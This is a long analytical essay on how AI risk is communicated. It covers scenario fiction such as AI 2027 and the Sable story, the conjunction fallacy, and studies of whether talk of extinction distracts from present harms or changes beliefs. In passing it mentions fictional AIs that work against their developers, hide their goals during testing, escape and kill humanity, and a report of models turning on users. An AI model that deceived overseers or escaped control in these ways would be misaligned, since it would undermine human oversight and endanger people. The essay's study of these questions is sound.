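Some people who warn about AI now write stories of their own. In April 2025, a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, which describes the next few years as if they had already happened. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and signed the 2024 letter asking for a right to warn. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents, each doing more of the work of designing the next, while a Chinese rival struggles to keep up. Then staff find signs that the newest agent is working against them. In one of two endings, the company races on and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control, which leaves a handful of people with enormous power.

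Kokotajlo and his co-authors said they were trying to predict what would happen and were not recommending either ending. Their reason for choosing this form is much like Finn's. To write the next month of a story in which AI speeds up AI research, an author has to decide how much faster the research goes, who in government knows about it and what they do. Readers can then point to the exact step they don't believe, which is hard to do with a one-sentence statement about extinction.

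Yudkowsky has also used fiction. He and Nate Soares open the chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with parables. One, about birdlike aliens who think it obviously right for a nest to hold a prime number of stones, is meant to show that an intelligent mind could care deeply about something that seems arbitrary to us. The middle of the book is a story about Sable, an AI that escapes from the company that trained it and wipes out humanity.

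#### Why detail lowers the odds

Yudkowsky pointed out a weakness of scenarios like these in 2007, when he complained of the "burdensome details" in films. A story with two events can never be more probable than either event alone, because both have to happen. Yet detail makes a story easier to believe. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1982 with a group of professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would break off relations. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although relations could also break off without an invasion.

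The effect adds up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century, and that a writer turns this into a story by adding four details.

| The story so far | Chance of the new detail, given the rest | Chance of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a global catastrophe this century | | 10% |
| It does so with an engineered virus | 40% | 4% |
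| An American company built the AI | 60% | 2.4% |
| The AI had hidden its goals during testing | 50% | 1.2% |
| It happens in 2035 | 10% | 0.12% |

No single detail is far-fetched, but the whole story has only about a 1 in 800 chance of coming true. It is also much more gripping than the first line alone. A reader who finishes it thinking it will probably happen has made the same mistake as the forecasters.

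Sceptics are prone to the opposite mistake of dismissing a catastrophe because one route to it has been ruled out. Suppose a biologist proves that no AI could ever make such a virus. Stories with a virus accounted for only 4 of the original 10 percentage points, so at least 6 remain, and perhaps more, since an AI that could not make a virus might find another way.

It therefore matters which parts of a scenario the outcome depends on. It doesn't depend on the year being 2035, but every version of the story requires AI to become capable enough to do such damage and people to fail to stop it. A critic who casts doubt on either requirement gives a reason to lower the 10% estimate.

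Yudkowsky and Soares try to avoid the problem by telling readers that events will not unfold as they do for Sable. They compare their forecast to one about a chess match between an amateur and a far stronger player, where anyone can predict the winner without being able to predict the moves. The comparison explains how they can be sure of the outcome without knowing how it will come about, but it doesn't show that their certainty is justified. We know from millions of finished games that the stronger chess player will win, but there has not yet been a contest between humans and a far more capable AI.

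The parables avoid the conjunction problem because they are not predictions. But the aliens care about prime numbers only because Yudkowsky and Soares wrote them that way. A reader persuaded by the parable understands the claim about minds but still needs evidence from real AI systems to know whether it is true of them.

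## Whether talk of extinction reduces concern about present harms

The complaint that warnings of extinction distract from present harms came up again after the Anthropic resignation in September 2026. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that a debate between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons.

This distraction hypothesis contains three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

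- People who hear about extinction become less worried about harms such as discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Survey experiments can test this.
- News organisations that report on extinction publish less about present harms. Testing this requires counts of what they publish.
- Governments, funders and researchers who take extinction seriously put less money and time into present harms. The evidence would have to come from budgets, laws and agendas.

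Any of these could be true without the others. For example, voters might stay just as angry about deepfakes while a legislative committee spends its limited time on superintelligence.

### What people worry about

The best evidence on individuals comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

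Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate risks, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in how sensational they were.

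Participants rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

In Study 1, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans about capability only. They then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about those two separately. In Study 3, in June, they asked 4,800 Americans all three questions. Nobody took part in more than one study.

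The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's average ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Present harms: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
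| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Present harms: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Present harms: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Present harms: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would probably meet that threshold by luck even if the headlines did nothing. They adjusted the P values upwards to compensate.

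The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven changes in concern about present harms were also positive, whereas they should have been negative if the headlines had distracted people. Only one of those six was statistically significant after the adjustment, so the safest reading is that the headlines had little effect on concern about present harms. There is a slight hint that hearing about one danger makes AI seem more dangerous in general.

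#### The result that went the other way

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which the critics would predict. People may think a biased hiring tool matters less after reading about the end of humanity. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and that difference is too small to justify dismissing the result.

The better reason to doubt the fall is that Study 3, which had more participants, found a rise of 0.11. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the true effect in Study 3 could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4. This makes a fall as large as 0.42 unlikely, but a small one is still possible. A crude average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale.

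The studies also differed in two ways that might explain their conflicting results, though nobody knows whether either does. Half the people in Study 2 were British. Each participant in that study also rated only one randomly chosen example of a present harm, while those in Study 3 rated every example.

Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if existential harms could include human extinction. The ten-point scale may not have left them enough room to rate extinction above other very serious harms.

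#### What five headlines can show

These experiments are strong evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which reading about extinction immediately makes people care less about everything else. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of news coverage. The effect of reading five headlines might wear off within hours, or a tiny effect might add up if people see such headlines every day.

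Rating scales also don't make people choose between risks, which is the choice the critics are worried about. Someone can give every risk ten out of ten without having time to read every article or campaign on every issue. A tougher test would make people divide a fixed sum of money between causes. Studies 1 and 2 did include some questions closer to this, such as ranking the risks and signing a petition for responsible AI, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of the distraction hypothesis on the ratings.

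The experiment also only added headlines, so the people who read about extinction still saw everything the control group saw. On a real front page, a story about extinction may replace one about a wrongful arrest, and readers who never hear about the arrest can't worry about it. The experiment could not detect that loss of concern.

Finally, the participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research studies. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, but that does not make them representative of the public in other respects. Very few participants can have been editors, legislators or people who award research grants, whose attention matters most to the critics. All three studies also predate the AI employees' warnings of 2026.

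Hoes and Gilardi are more careful in their text than in their title. They write that they found no consistent evidence that existential risk narratives "systematically distract" people from immediate harms, and their results support this. Arvind Narayanan, who had helped argue that both 2023 letters distracted from present harms, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong. He added that he had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments were not the reason.

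### What the news covers

If extinction dominated news about AI, it should make up a large share of the stories about what could go wrong. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) measured this in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, using 42,853 English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify and summarise any negative effects mentioned. The model found some in 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

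| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, political deception |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, effects on mental health |
| Content safety | 8.29% | Child abuse material, sexual deepfakes |
| Existential | 7.24% | Human extinction, loss of control |
| Environmental | 1.86% | Energy and water use |

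One article could count towards several types of risk. Societal risks were the most common type in all six world regions. Existential risks appeared in 9.0% of the European articles and 6.7% of the North American ones, and right-wing outlets mentioned them more often than left-wing outlets (9.1% against 6.8%). Less than 3% of all 42,853 articles about AI mentioned existential risks.

These figures suggest that extinction did not dominate the news, but they offer the critics some support. Extinction received almost as much coverage as content safety, which includes child abuse material, and about four times as much as environmental damage. Critics such as Paris Marx, who think environmental damage is the greater threat, could fairly say that the press had its priorities wrong. That would not show that the extinction stories caused the press to neglect environmental damage.

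#### How far to trust the labels

GPT-4o had difficulty sorting articles by type of risk. Two of the researchers first labelled 1,060 summaries by hand and almost always agreed. GPT-4o then labelled the same summaries and scored 0.60 on a measure that combines the share of true cases it found with the share of its labels that were correct, where 1 is perfect. It chose a plainly irrelevant category in about 15% of cases.

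Allaham and his colleagues therefore reported only the six types of risk for which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the true cases. This limits the likely error in the existential figure. Even if GPT-4o missed 30% of the existential stories and never applied the label by mistake, their true share would be only about 10%.

The choice of articles is a bigger problem. They were all in English, none came from Latin America, and the researchers could download only about a quarter of the ones they wanted, partly because of paywalls. The categories also don't cleanly separate present harms from future ones. "Societal" risks include both jobs AI has already taken and people's fear that it will one day take theirs. A short item on an inside page also counts as much as a front-page story.

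In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) repeated the analysis for six countries with a different list of risks. Socioeconomic and environmental harms, which that list combines into one category, again ranked first.

#### Before and after ChatGPT

Shares like these cannot show whether one kind of story reduced coverage of another, but changes in the news over time can help. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022.

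The study used software that recognises the kind of situation a word describes. The word "warning", for example, implies a speaker and something to be warned about. After the launch, words describing a warning became three times as common in sentences about AI. The share of articles with any language of danger rose less, from 37.7% to 44.8%.

The researchers then read 400 of the sentences about danger themselves. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them before the launch and about two thirds afterwards. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific misuses, such as fraud and abuse. The share of sentences with only a vague threat, such as an unexplained mention of "AI risks", also roughly doubled, to about 30%. Some of these vague threats may refer to extinction.

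Total coverage grew much faster than any of these shares. The sample averages 132 articles a month before the launch and 842 afterwards. Given the shares above, articles mentioning danger rose from roughly 50 a month to almost 380. The researchers found the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones, so the real increase could be smaller. But when coverage of a subject grows this quickly, stories about extinction and stories about fraud can both increase.

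The period ended on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The study therefore covers the reaction to the pause letter but almost none of the reaction to the statement.

Opinion pages are a better place to look for displacement because their space is limited. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Short-term risks were a central concern in 31 pieces and long-term or hypothetical risks in 11, while 32 were not mainly about risk. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT's release, but warnings about short-term risks increased more. No politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risks. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces that focused on them.

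The sample is small, and one of the researchers had taken part in the debate by co-writing a piece whose headline translates as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", though a colleague classified that piece for the study. In Sweden, at least, newspapers printed more about present harms in the same months that alarm about extinction grew.

#### Competition from business news

Subjects other than extinction could also crowd out attention to present harms. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review in which Saba Rebecca Brause and co-authors examined 30 studies and found that most coverage of AI was positive and treated it as an economic story. Reporters covering product launches also have less time to investigate harms such as biased benefits systems.

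*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) provides some evidence on this question from the *Wall Street Journal*. Articles that combined AI terms with words such as "risk" or "threat" rose from 0.31% of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Shen used software to sort these articles into topics, then matched the topics to a standard list of AI risks. Privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm each matched at least one topic. Discrimination matched none, but neither did the category for failures of AI systems themselves, which includes the most severe failures.

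Extinction and discrimination both seem to have been marginal subjects in the *Journal*, which mostly covered business. If extinction had pushed discrimination out, we would expect a large topic about AI systems going out of control, and there was none. But the method is rough. Articles about extinction did appear, including one on a "godfather of AI" who feared it, and the peaks in Shen's "misinformation" series came mainly from news about AI laws and policy.

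#### Coverage in 2026

Several studies of news coverage came out in 2026, but they provide little evidence about coverage that year. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, all published by September 2024. They found that North American newspapers drew more cautionary lessons about AI than newspapers in China, India and the Middle East. But North American newspapers were more negative in general. About 33% of their AI articles were negative, compared with 41% of their other articles. Adjusting for this general negativity reduced the gap in cautionary lessons from 15 percentage points to 5. Piper and Pearman did not separate extinction from other worries.

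*Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading US dailies, found that coverage was cautious and focused on everyday uses and current effects rather than speculative futures. This agrees with the earlier counts.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects media reports of AI incidents and hazards. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (OECD, 2026) sorts these reports into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, and finds that some themes' share of the coverage grew while others' shrank. Present harms therefore compete with each other for coverage, regardless of how much extinction receives. The monitor's website also notes that incidents get more attention than they used to but make up a smaller share of all AI news. Talk of extinction could have reduced that share by drawing attention away from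 present harms, but so could a boom in business news about AI.

The most important gap in the data is September 2026, because the counts that separate existential risks from other kinds stop in 2024. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, complained that the press had spent weeks telling people that software was about to kill everyone. If that is even roughly right, extinction may have taken up far more than 7% of that month's coverage of AI risks. Without counts for those weeks, it is unclear whether stories about present harms became rarer. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) points out that large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still fairly scarce.

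### Where institutions put their money and time

The claim about institutions probably matters most to the critics, since governments can do more about a discriminatory algorithm than newspaper readers can. It is also the claim with the weakest evidence for and against it.

*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) states the claim most fully. It argues that high-profile warnings such as the extinction statement, amplified by the English-language press, shaped two of the most influential international efforts to govern AI, the UK's AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process. It says both prioritized speculative catastrophes and a narrow, technical idea of safety, creating a "visibility gap" between what AI is already doing to people and what policymakers discuss.

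To show what policymakers were missing, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms into 14 categories, ranging from effects on individuals to effects on the environment. A substantial number of the papers were about bias and discrimination. The review is good evidence that researchers had documented the harms, but the team did not measure how much attention policymakers gave them. They did not count the summit sessions on each kind of risk, or compare budgets or laws.

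A summit about one subject also says little about what governments do elsewhere, such as the EU's work on emotion-recognition software.

#### How neglect could happen

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes how an institution could neglect present harms without anyone intending it. If governments and funders took "AI safety" to mean only preventing catastrophes from future systems, they would choose research projects by their contribution to that goal and would not consult experts in present harms. Companies could talk constantly about safety while resisting effective rules. These consequences of a narrow definition are plausible, but the account does not show that governments have adopted one. Researchers could check this by looking at who receives safety grants and who is invited to official discussions.

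*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) also argues that stories about AI risk limit what governments do. It distinguishes people who warn of extinction, critics who stress present harms, and accelerationists, who want to build AI as fast as possible and see regulation as a threat to innovation. The accelerationists complicate the distraction hypothesis, because a government that does nothing about biased algorithms may have listened to them rather than to people who warn of extinction.

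Narayanan no longer believes the claim about institutions either. In his response to Hoes and Gilardi, he distinguished distraction in individual opinions from distraction among the coalitions that influence policy, and said that neither had happened. He pointed to several cases, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in which campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics had benefited from each other's efforts though they were unwilling to work together. But these few cases don't rule out neglect elsewhere.

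#### The missing figures

Companies' annual reports are one measure of how much attention institutions pay to AI risk. According to *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), the share of reports mentioning it rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, with the biggest jump in 2024. Total attention grew enormously, as it did in the news, so several concerns could have grown at once. But these figures do not distinguish between types of risk, and mentioning a risk in an annual report commits a company to very little.

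Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, contrast Domínguez Hernández and colleagues with Hoes and Gilardi, and treat the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulation as open questions. That is fair because public surveys cannot show how a ministry divides its budget, and none of the works on institutions described above includes figures on spending, legislation or summit agendas by type of risk.

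Such figures would be most useful if they covered the periods before and after the spring of 2023, when the two best-known letters came out. They would need careful interpretation, because money spent on extinction risk has not always come at the expense of work on present harms. Jaan Tallinn paid for the conference behind the first open letter, and if he had not cared about existential risk, he might have spent the money on something unrelated to AI. But when a public research council has a fixed budget for AI, each grant for work on extinction leaves less for work on discrimination. Legislative time is even harder to expand, so the hours that committees spend on each kind of risk would be a particularly good test.

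## Whether stories and wording change what people believe

People who complain about *Terminator* pictures, or about phrases like "powerful digital minds", assume that images and wording affect what readers believe about AI. Yudkowsky assumed the same about films. Researchers have since tested names, pictures, a film and human-like wording, and have compared keen viewers of science fiction with other people. They have mostly found small effects or none. Plain statements that AI is dangerous seem to have a larger effect, although the most striking figure, from an event at Harvard in March 2026, overstates how much people changed their minds.

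### Names and pictures

Shortly before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013, the *Forbes* writer Gregory McNeal accused Human Rights Watch of using scare tactics. His accusation makes sense only if "killer robots" frightens people more than a drier name would. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who studied the campaign, tested this in a survey of 1,000 Americans and described the result on the blog Duck of Minerva. For a question about letting machines choose targets, half the respondents read a version that used military jargon about "weapons", and the other half read one about "lethal robots". A second question used either "autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them strongly, and the wording made almost no difference.

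Carpenter and a colleague, Kevin Young, later looked for an effect of films as well. They explain in Good Authority that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered this before the questions about autonomous weapons, so that they already had the films in mind, and half answered it afterwards. Neither the name nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. (Young and Carpenter may have used the data from Carpenter's earlier survey, so the two results on the name may not be independent.)

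Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and that seeing questions about films first strengthened their opposition. The second finding is better evidence because they controlled who saw the film questions first, whereas science-fiction fans may differ from other people in many other ways. But this effect appeared only among the most devoted viewers, and results from a small part of a sample are often flukes.

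A list of film titles is also a weak test of whether films change opinions, because most Americans already know what the Terminator is. If the films had shaped their view of armed robots years earlier, both halves of the sample would show the effect equally and the comparison would miss it. Young and Carpenter also have some evidence against this earlier influence. When they asked people to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction and most gave moral or tactical reasons, though people don't always know where their opinions come from.

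The name may also have helped to attract press coverage, which it could do without changing what readers thought of the subject. Campaigners told Carpenter that they had chosen it mainly to interest the media, and it seemed to have worked.

Pictures may matter more when the text beside them makes the same point. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that some of the team had published the year before. Participants saw images of either menacing AI, such as Skynet, or friendly helper robots. They also read about AI as either a tool of progress or a Pandora's box of dangers that can't be put back. Support for AI was lowest among people who got the menacing images with the Pandora's box message, and highest among those who got the friendly robots with the hopeful one. An editor who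 puts a picture of the Terminator above a story about catastrophe may therefore strengthen the story's message.

However, Obozintsev, in a thesis at the University of Delaware, found that messages of the same two kinds had hardly any effect on people's emotions or opinions. Combining them made people feel more positive about AI, but Obozintsev detected no other effect. The participants did mention threatening computers and killer robots when they described AI in their own words, so the images had stayed with them.

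### A film about a friendly robot

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch the whole of either *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview a man building a time machine. Both are science-fiction films from 2012 of almost the same length, and the students found them equally absorbing, but only *Robot & Frank* has a robot in it.

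The students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what a care robot was, scoring a full point higher on a five-point scale. The gap was still 0.97 points two weeks later. But they were not clearly more willing to use such a robot. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points straight after the film, with a margin of error of about half a point either way. The experiment had too few students to rule out that the film made them somewhat keener or slightly less keen.

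Appel and colleagues also report an indirect effect. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robot, students with a clearer idea were more likely to feel that robots fitted their values, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Only the first step is experimental, because the researchers controlled only who saw the film. The later steps are correlations, and students who liked robots anyway would probably have said both that robots fitted their values and that they would use one.

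The gain in clarity is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the statements was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and the students had just watched a robot support an elderly person. The result does show that people remember what they learn about a technology from a film. Appel and colleagues cite other experiments in which people who had read a story used its claims, including false ones, to answer questions about the real world. Readers did this less when the story was a fantasy. That supports a mild version of Yudkowsky's complaint, since readers seem to discount fantasy stories without ignoring them.

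None of this shows how a frightening film affects viewers. Appel and colleagues say that a story about dangerous technology and human arrogance might put people off.

### What regular viewers think

Surveys can cover years of viewing, but they make it harder to tell cause from effect. People who love technology may watch science fiction for that reason, and surveyed viewers would then tend to like AI even if no film had ever changed anyone's mind.

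Brewer and colleagues reduced this problem by questioning the same people twice. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and surveyed 1,205 of them again six months later. People who often watched science fiction were no more or less supportive of AI than others, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, education and politics. How often people watched it also did not predict how their support changed by the autumn.

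Viewers who also followed technology news ended up more supportive of AI than their earlier answers would suggest, while those who often talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues ended up less supportive. Brewer and colleagues suggest that frightening films give people more to talk about than reassuring ones, while the news at that time made the frightening ones seem far-fetched. This is plausible, but the combinations of viewing, news and conversation they tested explained less than one percentage point of the variation in people's later attitudes.

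The researchers had also asked everyone for the first thing that came to mind about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, but only 35 of the 1,936 people named the *Terminator* films or Skynet. People who mentioned science fiction were no less supportive of AI than the rest.

People seem much more likely to associate AI with killer robots when a survey offers them as an option. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 and gave them a list of images to choose from. About 43% chose killer robots as something they associated with AI, and 53% chose helpful robots. Only 19% ticked "take over the world" when asked what AI can do, so many people evidently associate AI with killer robots without believing it could take over.

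People who got their information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over. Nader and colleagues report that the odds of believing in a takeover were 1.3 times as high among people who found films and games realistic, but this link is weak. On the published counts, 108 of the 455 people who found entertainment realistic believed in a takeover (24%), compared with 33 of the 175 who did not (19%). A gap that size could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Nader and colleagues call it statistically significant, perhaps because their test also included people who were undecided about realism.

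Even a strong link between finding films realistic and expecting an AI takeover would be hard to interpret, because anyone who already expects a takeover has a reason to find *The Terminator* realistic. The people who found entertainment realistic also had 2.8 times the odds of being optimistic about AI's future, which doesn't suggest that films had made them afraid of AI.

In *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 Americans in February 2024 and found that frequent viewers of science fiction were more in favour of technology for copying human minds into computers. Some science fiction makes this technology frightening. The series *Black Mirror*, for example, has shown such a copy being electrocuted repeatedly. The finding is only a correlation, and mind uploading is a different subject from AI risk, but it counts against the idea that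 dark stories make people reject the technology they depict.

### Machines that "think" and "decide"

Anthropomorphic language describes a machine as if it were a person, such as by saying it thinks, wants or decides. Gebru and colleagues objected to the 2023 pause letter's use of such language because they thought it made people trust chatbots too much and hid the companies responsible for them.

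Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers. They took three published articles about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and three about recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy, and edited each set into two versions with the same content. In one version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

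Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited 900 Americans without a background in computing and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Each person read seven or eight pages and answered questions before and after. The study used 13 measures, including who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of AI, and whether AI is good for society.

Hou and colleagues compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Unlike an ordinary P value, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the results are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it has the kind of effect the researchers were looking for.

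When the results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, by factors of about 4 to 9. It was inconclusive on the other measure, whether AI will become as good as human teachers. The results on blame bear directly on what Gebru and colleagues feared. Readers of the human-like version were no more inclined to blame the AI system and no less inclined to blame its developer. Hou and colleagues also cite a 2024 study that found no overall effect of human-like descriptions on trust in AI products. Emily Bender, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" with Gebru, also co-wrote that study.

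These results make it unlikely that a few human-like verbs in an article change many minds by themselves. They are weaker evidence about the effect of hearing for years that chatbots "think" and "hallucinate", because the participants who read the plain version had presumably heard such language many times before, and a few pages without it could hardly undo that.

### Seven pages of warnings

Hou and colleagues also wanted to know whether reading anything could change people's answers in one sitting. They gave a fifth group, of 97 people, a different kind of text, with excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and an Anthropic report on experiments in which AI models turned against their users.

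It did, on some questions. The table shows the average change in each group on three five-point scales.

| What people rated | Language models, human-like wording | Language models, plain wording | Recommendation systems, human-like wording | Recommendation systems, plain wording | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How good AI is for society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| How much safety testing can achieve | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
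| Whether people may lose control of AI | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |

Hou and colleagues call the effect of the warnings substantial. The average answer on AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and the average on safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Both changes are smaller than the half point that the researchers had set as a small but meaningful effect. The Bayes factor in favour of a change on AI's effect on society was 147,324, but this measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size. Of the other 11 measures, three showed evidence of little or no change and eight, including loss of control, were inconclusive.

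These figures can be misleading because they compare the group only with its own earlier answers. For safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading. For example, they first asked whether people might come to rely too much on AI, and afterwards whether people might be unable to turn it off. The later statements about control were harder to agree with, so agreement fell in every group.

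Comparing the groups gives a better idea of the warnings' effect. Agreement that people may lose control fell least among those who read the warnings, about 0.2 points less than among those who read neutral texts on language models. Relative to that neutral group, their views of AI's effect on society and of safety testing also became about half a point more negative. Hou and colleagues did not test these differences, and the group was small, so the figures are rough estimates. They suggest that the warnings had a modest effect on several beliefs, including the one about control.

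The warnings may also have led people to describe AI in more human terms when they recounted a conversation with a chatbot. The Bayes factor for this was 2.7, which the researchers class as inconclusive.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and then took audience questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

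About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 of them. Those 89 people's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. They were asked to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded.

This change is less dramatic than it sounds. Most of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the reported medians are the midpoints of those ranges. If the middle person in the sample moves up by one range, the median jumps by 20 points. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

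The change depended on how much people had already heard about the arguments.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

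All the groups started with similar estimates, but by the end those who had known less tended to give higher ones, so the newcomers were not just catching up with people who knew more. One explanation is that newcomers were hearing a strong case for the first time and did not yet know the best replies to it. Another is that the experts had made up their minds long ago. The fall among the experts is very weak evidence because it comes from two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much people thought they had known.

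It is hard to tell from the survey how the talk would affect other people. The audience had chosen to come and was already unusually worried, so it may have been readier than most people to believe Soares. But people who are already worried have less room to become more so, and a sceptical audience might have changed its views more, or walked out.

There was also no control group. If another audience had answered the same questions before and after a lecture on astronomy, for example, Kestin and Soares could have subtracted any change that came from answering twice. Some of the rise could have come from thinking about the subject for an hour, or from wanting to be polite to the speaker, though the survey was anonymous. One of the two people reporting the results was the speaker whose persuasiveness they measured.

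The direction of the change is still believable, because Hoes and Gilardi, who did use control groups, found a change in the same direction.

### Length and time

Across these studies, people responded more to an explicit claim that AI is dangerous than to a name, a reminder of a film or a human-like verb. That makes sense, since a claim gives readers something to believe or reject, while "killer robots" and "autonomous weapons" are two names for the same thing. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the warnings ran to seven or eight pages and the Harvard event lasted an hour, whereas Carpenter changed only a few words. A fairer test would show one group a frightening film and give another a lecture of the same length that made the same claims.

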